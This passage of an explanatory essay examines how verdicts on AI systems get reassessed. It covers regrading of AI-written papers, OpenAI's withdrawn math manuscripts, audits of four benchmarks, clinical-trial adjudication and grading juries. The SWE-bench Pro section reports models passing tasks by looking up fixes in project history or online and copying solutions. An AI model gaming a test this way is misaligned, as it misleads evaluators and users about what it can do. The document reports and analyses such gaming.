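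These were the first human verdicts on the two papers, but AI reviewers had already read the drafts. The agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and mostly returned a "Weak Reject". An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts, and the agent gave that opinion too much weight. The researchers' grades were harsher than most of the AI reviews but agreed with them, and contradicted the most lenient one. As evidence about AI research in general, the study qualifies the earlier acceptances but doesn't overturn them, because nobody regraded the papers by Sakana's and Intology's systems.

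The graders knew the subject very well, having spent months on the same questions, but they were not independent. They knew that an AI agent had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Stephan Rabanser was on both the core team that ran the experiment and the team that wrote one of the original papers. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed these conflicts and released the reviews and what other material they could. The verdict probably doesn't depend on the graders' sympathies, because both of the agent's papers also exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected before review.

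Kirgis and colleagues also tried to elicit better work. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, the agent read less of the literature and wrote worse. More reasoning helped, but not enough to change the verdict. They then repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found real data where the other had relied mostly on synthetic shifts, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and made no novel contribution. Anthropic had deliberately limited its stronger Fable 5 model on this kind of work, so the team couldn't test whether it would do better. Their verdict is therefore fairly strong for the two systems they tested but weak for the best systems available.

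A reversed acceptance can also be due to chance. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, the second will reject about 12 of the first committee's 25 choices and accept about 12 of the 75 that the first rejected. It overturns about half of the acceptances but only about a sixth of the rejections, even though neither committee is better. When few papers are accepted, a reversed acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the second graders knew more.

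### One sign error and three withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. A day later it withdrew three over a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements.

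Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts but doesn't say whether they worked for the company. Either way, the finding is easy to believe because OpenAI confirmed it against its own interest. It is harder to tell how well the remaining manuscripts would hold up under the same scrutiny.

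Seventeen manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total, were withdrawn or revised, but that figure is not an error rate, because outsiders had had only a day to read the manuscripts. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof.

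The withdrawals also show why reversals are hard to count. One mistake led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts because two of them relied on the third, so counting three failures would overstate how often the model makes independent mistakes. A count of errors could also greatly understate the damage when many other results depend on a single faulty one.

Lean would have caught the sign error if the formal version had followed the same argument, but it would not have caught the mistake in the Erdős case. Jiang and colleagues stress that a computer-checked proof doesn't establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new. A mathematician who knows the literature still has to check both.

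Readers also need to know how often the model failed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each of the 372 groups of papers answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems. Sutherland wants the company to also release the problems the model couldn't solve. Those would qualify a claim about the model's general ability more than three withdrawals do.

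### When the questions are wrong

Checking a test's questions for faults can change the score of every system that has taken it. Auditors have found faults in a large share of the questions in four widely used benchmarks. OpenAI checked two programming tests, and Epoch AI checked its own FrontierMath. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

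| Test | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Share found faulty | Auditor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500 tasks, which its o3 model often failed | 59.4% of the 138 | Had built the set, and sells models that the test ranks |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | All 731 public tasks by automatic filter, then 286 in depth | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 | Had recommended the test, and sells models that it ranks |
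| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | The full set of 350 problems | 42% | Had built the set, with OpenAI's money |
| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 29% | Used its own agent in the audit |

#### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model receives a problem report from a real software project and has to fix the code. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% but was rising slowly, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

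At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not reliably solve, and another team verified any fault they reported. In one example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentioned that name, so a programmer could fix the problem properly and still fail.

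The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the set of 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one of them, its reasoning contained information about a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested its own, Anthropic's and Google's models and found that all of them could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Memorised solutions had raised the models' scores, which the faulty tests had lowered.

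#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 to be. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the real number could be higher. The engineers were particularly likely to find tests that an incomplete fix could pass, which they chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

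The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, which shouldn't be possible if about 30% are broken and can't be solved. Some broken tasks must therefore have been passable, perhaps because the tests were weak or because models looked up the fixes. Cursor, which makes programming software and its own AI model, reran the test and found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from looking up the fix in the project's history or online, according to Hyrax (2026), a company blog. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but its own model's score fell by a similar amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after seeing models copy solutions.

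#### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, yet more than two in five had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released the corrected version in June, after human review. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. The errors affected 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 38% of those in Tier 4.

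Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, as one would expect if faulty answer keys had lowered every model's score alike. Comparisons between small groups of problems are less robust. On the old set, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems than on those open to OpenAI, but part of that gap could be due to more faulty problems in the open group.

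#### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI led the collection of 2,500 very hard questions from experts around the world for Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse tested its agent on some of them, noticed mistakes, and used the agent and independent specialists to compare the official answers with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature directly contradicted about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

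According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. The organisers then increased the share of faulty questions by keeping those that leading AI models got wrong, since a model will usually "fail" a question whose official answer is mistaken. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the filter keeps all 5 faulty questions but only 19 of the 95 sound ones, so 21% of the final exam is faulty. The faulty share rises as models improve, reaching 34% if they can answer 90% of the sound questions.

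The organisers had already asked the public to look for major errors, with Scale AI offering rewards about a month after the exam was announced. After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers checked questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of them. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how disagreement was counted, but even the lower figure puts nearly one in five of these questions in doubt. Both parties had a stake, since the organisers were defending their exam and FutureHouse was showing what its agent could do.

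### Confirmations, and why fewer people hear of them

Some reassessments uphold the first verdict. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample in Erdős's geometry problem about points a unit distance apart, and Bloom helped verify the paper. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that in August he called Astra's ten results "big news". His praise is more credible because he had publicly contradicted OpenAI the year before. Lean had checked all ten proofs, but none had yet been peer reviewed. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports objections from mathematicians, but these concerned OpenAI's academic conduct.

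A reanalysis that supports a finding can still be mistaken for a refutation. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study in *Science* in which talking to an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. After finding inconsistencies in their data, they reanalysed it, and they say the finding still stands. The journal nevertheless issued an expression of concern, and Retraction Watch's headline was about *Science* flagging the paper. The reanalysis is only moderate evidence, because the researchers were checking their own work, but a reader who saw only the headline would probably assume that the finding had been overturned.

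Reversals are easier to notice than confirmations because they leave a deleted post, a withdrawal notice or a new version of a benchmark. Someone who regrades ten proofs and agrees with every mark has little to report. Mathematicians and journalists are also more likely to check a surprising claim. They probably would not have contradicted Weil if he had posted only that GPT-5 was good at finding papers.

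Checking surprising claims first is sensible, but it makes the published record a poor guide to how often verdicts are wrong. Suppose that evaluators issue 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are surprising, and that 30% of the surprising verdicts and 5% of the ordinary ones are wrong. If somebody checks every surprising verdict but only one in twenty of the others, about 22% of the checks will lead to a reversal, although only 7.5% of all the verdicts are wrong. If the press then covers 80% of the reversals and 10% of the confirmations, reversals will make up about 70% of the publicized reassessments. More than half of the wrong verdicts will still stand because they seemed ordinary and nobody checked them.

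Selective checking can also favour one side. A developer has much more reason to look for broken questions among those its model failed than among those it passed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. It left out the other 362 tasks. If weak tests were as common there as the engineers later found them to be in SWE-bench Pro, about 34 of those tasks would have tests that pass an incomplete fix.

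## Whether a specialist's verdict should replace the first one

In most stroke trials, doctors at each hospital judge how a patient has fared, and a central team of experts then judges the same case. The analysis usually uses only the experts' judgement, according to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, though a few trials combine the two. Routinely replacing the first verdict with the experts' is simple and gives the last word to people who know the subject. It also discards whatever the first evaluator got right, so anyone who wants the same rule for AI evaluations needs to justify it.

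The argument has four premises:

1. The specialist makes fewer mistakes than the first evaluator on this particular task.
2. The specialist has no greater conflict of interest.
3. The specialist saw at least the same evidence.
4. Both of them answered the same question.

If all four premises hold and a user has room for only one verdict, it should be the specialist's. But any of the premises can fail, and a user can seldom tell from the verdict alone whether one has.

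### A case against each premise

A later expert isn't always better. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* compared two expert committees' verdicts on the same 998 suspected hospitalisations for heart failure in a trial of the diabetes drug sitagliptin. The committees agreed on 82.7% of them. The second committee rejected 102 events that the first had accepted, and accepted 71 that the first had rejected. The comparison doesn't show which committee made fewer mistakes, so it gives no reason to prefer the second. A specialist can also be worse than a generalist at the task. For example, a virologist may know the procedure but give up on the model after three prompts.

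Some specialists know more than the first evaluators but also have more to gain from the verdict. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI were well placed to find faults, but OpenAI sells models that the test ranks, and the audit covered only tasks that its own model often failed. Their verdict on a single task can still replace the first one, because any programmer can check it. In one task, for example, the description never mentions the function name that the hidden tests require. Their verdict on the whole test is harder to accept, because readers don't know what the engineers would have found in the other tasks.

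Specialists may have seen less evidence than the people they overrule. In heart failure trials, a committee usually works from documents that the hospital sends, while the local doctor has examined the patient. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, studied seven trials sponsored by the drug company Novartis. The committees confirmed 62% to 88% of the heart failure hospitalisations that local doctors had reported. In one trial, PARAGON-HF, nearly 92% of the rejections were due to inadequate documents.

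The rejected cases were probably not all false alarms. In another of the trials, the share of patients who later died was 36.4% among those whose first hospitalisation the experts had rejected, 36.7% among those whose hospitalisation they had confirmed, and 14.2% among those with none on record. The similar death rates don't prove that the experts were wrong, because a hospital stay for any reason is a bad sign in these patients. But a committee that rejects a case because the paperwork is missing has not found that the doctor was mistaken. A specialist is in much the same position if she has to judge how much of the work a person did from an AI system's final answer, without the logs.

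PARAGON-HF also shows how two evaluators can seem to disagree when they have answered different questions. The committee asked whether the documents met a strict definition of a heart failure event, and the trial's result was borderline on that basis. The result became nominally positive when experts later reviewed the events under looser criteria, and it was also nominally positive when based on the local doctors' reports. In First Proof, three referees passed ProofCouncil's partial answer to problem 3. A later specialist who called the problem "not solved", because nobody has fully settled it, would not be contradicting them.

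### The odds when two evaluators disagree

Suppose that all four premises do hold. Bayes' rule then gives the weight that a specialist's dissent deserves. It works with odds, where 1 to 1 means a 50% chance, and each verdict changes the odds by a fixed factor:

odds after = odds before × P(verdict if the proof is correct) / P(verdict if it is wrong)

Take a generalist who is right 80% of the time and a specialist who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely in both directions. The specialist's approval multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The generalist's objection multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. If the proof had an even chance of being correct beforehand, and only the specialist approves it, the odds become

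1 × 9 × 1/4 = 2.25

which is a chance of 2.25/3.25, or 69%. The specialist is probably right. But a user who discarded the generalist's verdict would put the chance at 90%, and would be wrong about three times as often as she expected.

If two generalists object, the odds that the claim is true fall to 9/16, a 36% chance. The chance is also 36% with a single objector if only one such claim in five is true, because the odds then start at 1 to 4. In both cases the most accurate evaluator is probably mistaken, and she would have to be right more than 94% of the time for the claim to be more likely true than false. One in five may be too high for a claim that a model has solved a famous open problem, so a surprising claim needs approval from more than one specialist.

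Evaluators often share errors, which changes these figures. Two generalists who learned the subject from the same textbook may misjudge the same step. If their errors have a correlation of one half, the specialist's lone approval is right 60% of the time instead of 36%. If they always err together, the second objection adds no information and the figure returns to 69%.

When the specialist and the generalist share errors with each other, the specialist's dissent becomes more credible and their agreement less so. With even odds beforehand, the result depends on how often both are wrong:

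| Chance that both are wrong | Specialist right when they disagree | Joint verdict right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 75% | 94% |
| 10% | 100% | 89% |

In the bottom row, the specialist errs only when the generalist does too, so she is right whenever they disagree. The danger is that both reach the same wrong verdict, because hardly anyone orders a reassessment when two evaluators agree.

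A specialist may also make one kind of error more often than the other. A strict specialist might pass only 5% of faulty proofs but reject 15% of sound ones, so she is still right 90% of the time when half the proofs are sound. If she approves a proof that a generalist rejected, there is an 81% chance that it is sound. If she rejects one that he approved, there is only a 61% chance that it is faulty. Since Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators give lower scores to work close to their own field, a specialist's unexpected approval may deserve more weight than her unexpected rejection. A stake in the developer has the opposite effect. If a specialist passes 90% of sound proofs but also 30% of faulty ones to please a client, her approval is weaker evidence than the generalist's objection.

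The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that it ignores the reasons specialists usually give for their verdicts. If a referee points out that a proof misquotes a theorem, the generalist can look up the theorem and change his mind, whatever the referee's track record. The odds matter when the reason is a judgement the generalist can't check, for example that any expert could fill a gap in the proof.

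### What second readings change in clinical trials

Medicine has used expert reassessment on a large scale. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* pooled 47 trials, with 275,078 patients, in which local assessors and a committee of experts had judged the same subjective outcome. The ratio of the treatment effect based on local verdicts to the one based on the committee's averaged 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), so on average the experts' reassessment did not change the estimated effect.

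The average does not show some differences in procedure. A ratio below 1 means the local verdicts made the new treatment look better than the committee's did.

| What the assessors knew and saw | Trials | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local assessors didn't know who got which treatment | 35 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Local assessors knew, and the committee judged events found independently of them | 2 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.12 |
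| Local assessors knew, and the committee judged the events they had found | 10 | 1.11 | 0.96 to 1.27 |

Each interval includes 1, and two trials are very few, but chance would not easily explain the differences between the three groups (p = 0.03). Cochrane's reviewers concluded that committees might matter most when local assessors know the treatment and misclassification is likely. The choice of cases also matters, because a committee that sees only what local staff reported can remove false events but can't add missed ones. Similarly, specialists who re-read only the proofs that a model passed would miss any correct proofs it rejected.

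In cancer trials, independent radiologists who don't know which treatment a patient received often re-read scans that local doctors have assessed. *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) compared treatment effects under the two readings, measured by the time until a patient's cancer grew or the patient died. The effects were about 4% weaker on the independent readings. Whether a result was statistically significant was the same under both readings in 40 of 46 comparisons.

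The local and central readings agreed on significance 87% of the time, but the reversals went mostly one way. Of the 22 results that were significant on the local readings, five (almost one in four) lost their significance on the central ones, while only one of the other 24 gained it. Local optimism may not explain all five, because hospitals may stop assessing a patient's tumours once the local doctor decides that the cancer has grown. A central reader who disagrees then never sees the later scans, and the central analysis loses statistical power. Regulators approved two of the five treatments based on the local readings.

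Lian and colleagues conclude that many trials could do without central review. All of them worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, which would save money if regulators agreed. They also concede that local doctors may have judged more carefully because they knew a central review would follow. If so, the reviews improved the local judgments even where they changed no results, much as unannounced back-checks may have done in Gujarat.

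Reviewers can also agree about a whole trial while often disagreeing about individual patients. Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the standard*, found that local and central reviewers of Merck's trials disagreed on whether the cancer had progressed in 17.7% of 20,908 cases. The rate was almost the same whether or not the local doctors could know which treatment a patient received, so favouritism can't explain much of the disagreement. Two competent reviewers may measure different tumours without either being wrong. Such disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of patients in two treatment groups, but they can't cancel out when the verdict concerns a single proof.

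A comparison group also cancels out leniency. Tang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review (BICR)*, looked at 23 comparisons of response rates in blood cancer. The odds of a response were 23% higher on the local readings than on the central ones for patients on the new treatment, and 30% higher for the control group. Because local readers were similarly lenient towards both groups, the estimated advantage of the new treatment hardly changed. Local and central readings also gave the same result on statistical significance in all 33 comparisons whose main outcome was time to progression. Several of the researchers work for Pfizer.

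Trials without a comparison group have no such protection, though researchers disagree about how much this matters. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, studied 17 mid-stage trials, most without a comparator, and found that local response rates were on average 24% above the central ones. Zettler (2025), in *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, found no overall difference in 20 uncontrolled trials and suggested that the earlier study may have found one because it did not weight trials by size. Tang and colleagues found almost no difference in 29 uncontrolled trials. But all of Zettler's trials had led to an approved drug, and 17 of the 20 used the central reading as their main outcome, so her sample would have missed most cases in which central readers overturned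 a local success.

She describes one such case herself. The KEYNOTE-695 trial of a melanoma treatment needed a response rate of at least 17%. Local doctors found 18.8%, which would have met that threshold, but central reviewers found 10.2%, which did not.

Many claims about AI resemble an uncontrolled trial. The claim that a model solved six of ten problems depends directly on how strict the graders were, whereas the claim that it solved more than another model can still hold if the graders were equally lenient to both. A specialist's second reading is therefore most likely to change a verdict when the claim is absolute, the sample is small and the score is close to the pass mark. It is a poor use of specialists' time when a benchmark with thousands of questions ranks two systems far apart. Expert review is also expensive in medicine, where Wandel and colleagues cite an estimate of more than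 £2,000 for each event that a committee corrects.

The trials mostly compare local and expert verdicts with each other, not with the truth, so they can show that a second reading changed little but not that either reading was correct. Researchers also don't always publish both verdicts. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) identified 149 reports of trials in which both local and central reviewers had judged progression, but only 92 gave both results. In those 92, local verdicts made the new treatment look about 5% better. If sponsors were more likely to leave out a reading that disagreed, the true difference is larger.

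### One success against many failures

The odds above treat "correct" and "wrong" alike, but showing that a model can do something takes different evidence from showing that it can't. One working exploit is enough to show that a model can write one, if the evaluator has ruled out human help, a copied answer and a fluke. To show that the model can't, the evaluator would have to try every prompt, tool and budget that somebody else might use.

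A later failure to reproduce a sound demonstration with weaker elicitation is therefore only weak evidence against it. Suppose a specialist repeats the task with a plainer prompt and fewer tools, and a capable model would succeed in only one run in ten under those conditions. Even if the model had the capability, ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time. Someone who was 99% sure after the original demonstration should now be about 97% sure. The ten failures are much stronger evidence against the claim that the model does the task *reliably*, because reliability is a success rate and each run is evidence about it.

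A flaw in the demonstration itself, such as the one Thomas Bloom pointed out in the Erdős case, can overturn it. If a specialist finds such a flaw, her verdict should replace the first one, even if she has no view on what the model could do in a better test.

A finding that a model lacks a capability is much more fragile than a finding that it has one. If 30 independent runs all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 10% (after *n* failures, below about 3/*n*), but only for the prompts and tools she used. Even a low success rate can matter, since a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts is useful to somebody who can make a thousand attempts and recognise a success. If the evaluator writes "no success in 30 runs with these tools", she claims only what she observed, and her statement remains true even if somebody else later succeeds.

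### When one mistake costs more than the other

A user has to act on a verdict as well as believe it, and the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. If *F* is the cost of acting on a capability that the model lacks, and *M* is the cost of failing to act on one that it has, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the model has it exceeds

F / (F + M)

For a dangerous capability, acting might mean restricting access to the model. If missing the danger would do 20 times as much harm as a needless restriction, an official should restrict access whenever the chance of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%.

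Suppose a generalist team that is right 80% of the time reports that the model can help with a dangerous procedure, and a specialist who is right 90% of the time says it can't. If the odds were even before either report, there is still a 31% chance that the model can help. If the starting chance was one in five, it is now 10%. The specialist is probably right in both cases, but the official should still keep the restriction. Starting from even odds, the specialist's all-clear would be enough by itself to lift the restriction only if the specialist were right nearly 99% of the time. If only the specialist saw a danger, the chance would be 69% from even odds, and the official should act at once.

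For a useful capability, caution instead means requiring strong evidence that the model has it. A hospital may lose four times as much by relying on a model that misreads scans as by passing up one that reads them well. It should then adopt the model only if the chance that it works is above 80%. A lone specialist's approval puts that chance at 69%, which is not enough.

The factors of 20 and 4 are invented, and a large enough factor can justify restricting anything. Restrictions also do harm that is easy to overlook, for instance to security teams who would have used the model to find and repair weaknesses. Critics have something definite to dispute if an official states the harms she assumed, but if she says only that she sided with the more cautious expert, they can't tell whether she weighed the harms at all.

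### Replace, average, publish both or wait

Supersession is one of four ways to treat a pair of conflicting verdicts.

| Rule | Where it works | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist's verdict replaces the first | The specialist has identified an error that others can check | The verdict rests on authority, or on less evidence |
| Average the two | Numerical scores with separate, unbiased errors | A yes and a no about the same proof |
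| Publish both | Readers can use the reasons for the disagreement | Somebody has to act on a single answer |
| Keep the more cautious verdict for now | Mistakes in one direction are much more costly | Nobody has a reason to settle the dispute |

When the verdicts are scores, averaging them can be more accurate than replacing the first with the specialist's. Suppose a specialist team's estimate of a model's success rate has a typical error of 6 percentage points and a generalist team's has one of 10, with independent errors and no bias. Using only the specialists' figure leaves an error of 6 points, while an average that gives the specialists about three-quarters of the weight has an error of 5.1. The average remains more accurate even if the generalists are too generous, as long as their bias is below about 12 points. But averaging makes no sense for a single proof, because "half solved"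 would describe neither evaluator's opinion.

Publishing both verdicts preserves the most information and makes it harder for a developer to show only the one it prefers. Users should expect at least this under the other three rules too, since a replaced verdict can turn out to have been right. But most readers will never weigh the two, and a headline has room for only one. Two scores without explanation don't help readers much either, so each evaluator should say what evidence they saw, what question they answered and what would change their mind.

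If the more cautious verdict stands until a dispute is settled, which verdict that is depends on the use. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely, so a company deciding how much programming to hand over to the model should provisionally assume the lowest, and an official worried about automated AI research should assume the highest. People could also use the rule to obstruct a decision. A rival could keep a restriction in place by finding one more expert to object, and a developer could delay a finding of danger in the same way if the default favoured release. A provisional verdict therefore needs an expiry date, and the parties have to know before the dispute begins who will settle it.

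## How disagreements between evaluators are settled

Two evaluators can disagree about a model because they tested different versions of it, elicited its abilities differently, used different pass marks, knew different things or wanted different results. Appointing another expert helps with only some of these problems.

| Cause | Can a further expert settle it? | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
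| Different model versions | No | A rerun on the same version with the same settings |
| Different elicitation | Only by running a new test | Each side tries the other's prompts and tools |
| Different pass marks or scoring rules | No | A clearer question, then rescoring |
| Different knowledge | Often | A stated reason that others can check |
| Different interests | Yes, if the expert has no stake | Regrading with the systems' names hidden |

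Evaluators may unknowingly test different versions of a model. MathArena, a website where researchers from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT compare models' mathematical ability, could not reproduce the scores OpenAI had published for gpt-oss. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that early hosting services ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason and always ran it at medium effort. Regrading the answers would not have revealed this. The team solved the problem by running the model themselves.

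Elicitation can matter just as much. MathArena at first limited models to 20 tool uses per problem on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. A user warned that this held some models back. When it raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Two evaluators using these limits could both grade every answer correctly and still report scores that differed by a factor of two.

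MathArena now tries to reproduce a developer's figures where possible, and publishes its own only once it can explain or remove any discrepancy. This policy catches mistakes, but it favours the developer's number, because an error that brings MathArena's score into line with the developer's leaves no discrepancy to investigate.

When evaluators disagree because they use different scoring rules, as with METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, they have to decide what they want to know. Differences in how a task is worded can also cause disagreement. Dekoninck and colleagues gave models plausible but false mathematical statements. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was asked whether statements were true, it judged 60.7% of the false ones correctly. When it was asked to prove the false ones, and earned points for objecting or admitting failure, it scored 13.8%. One evaluator could report that the model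 usually recognises false mathematics and another that it usually goes along with it, and a third mathematician could not say which was right.

Another expert is most useful when one evaluator knows something the other doesn't and can point to a flaw that others can check. Checkable reasons also help with conflicts of interest, because someone without a stake in the result can check a grader's reasons even though nobody can measure how much a stake influenced the grader.

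When evaluators disagree, it makes sense to start with the explanations that are quickest to check. Comparing version numbers, settings and scoring rules may take an afternoon, while finding a qualified specialist can take weeks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. Its report on outside assessments explains how to replicate a developer's tests and review its methods, but includes no procedure for settling disagreements that remain afterward.

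### A third grader or an editor

A blind third grader sees the output but not the first two grades, the graders' names or the name of the system. Suppose that two graders are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and that a third who is right 90% of the time decides whenever they disagree. The first two will both be right 64% of the time and will disagree 32% of the time, so the procedure will give the right verdict in

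0.64 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.928

or about 93% of cases. More than half of the remaining errors are cases where the first two graders were both wrong, which the third never sees. Even a perfect third grader would raise the figure only to 96%. Sending the third grader a random sample of the agreed cases as well would show how often this happens.

Blinding also prevents the third evaluator from learning about an error that one of the others has found. She could record her own grade first, then read the others' reasons and record whether she has changed her mind. If she changes it because of a specific faulty step, readers can check that step, but if she gives no reason, she may have deferred to a colleague.

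An editor reads the graders' reports and decides, as First Proof's editors did. Unlike an additional grader, an editor can discount a report that misread the question and ask another grader to explain an objection. But this discretion makes it easier to favour one system, especially if the editor knows which system produced the output.

### MathArena's jury

Another approach is to have the graders read each other's assessments and grade again. MathArena does this with AI models, and NVIDIA researchers adopted the procedure to test their own mathematical system. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe the rule as follows:

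1. Three AI models independently score a proof from 0 to 7.
2. If their scores differ by at most two points, the lowest score is final.
3. If the scores differ by more, every model grades the proof again after seeing the first-round assessments, and the lowest second-round score is final.

Scores of 7, 6 and 5 therefore give a final score of 5 without a second round, while scores of 7, 7 and 2 lead to one. If all three judges then give 7, the proof gets full marks. If the judge that gave 2 does so again, the final score is at most 2, whatever scores the others give.

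Dekoninck and colleagues explain that a bug in their software set the limit at two points, and they recommend one point in future. Moshkov and colleagues used a two-point limit. With a limit of one point, scores of 7, 6 and 5 would have led to a second round.

MathArena takes the lowest score because, in its experience, AI judges are too generous. If three judges each wrongly pass 30% of faulty proofs, and their errors are independent, this rule passes only 2.7% of faulty proofs. But if each judge also wrongly rejects 10% of sound proofs, the rule rejects about 27% of sound proofs.

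Taking the lowest score does not protect against errors that all the judges share. NVIDIA's system officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42. The system's own checkers and a separate jury following MathArena's rule both put its total at about 32. Both gave too much credit to two proofs that the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share, so adding a fourth similar model would probably not have helped.

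At MathArena, people make the final decision. When it graded the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, its jury of three models had a marking scheme and a way to run code, while NVIDIA's jury had neither. The MathArena team then reviewed every solution by hand. For two geometry problems with pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant flaw and concentrated on penalising those flaws consistently, so they would probably not have noticed an error that all three models had missed.

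MathArena's reviewers also found that small flaws in the wording of the marking schemes often misled the AI judges and caused much of their disagreement with the humans. The remedy for such disagreements is to improve the marking scheme rather than prolong the discussion.

### ProofLoom's second expert

ProofLoom is an AI system that translates published results about optimisation algorithms into Lean. Graders then judge how faithful and complete the Lean version is. In *ProofLoom*, Wang, Li and Yuan (2026) compared their system with six others on 15 tasks, which required 105 ratings.

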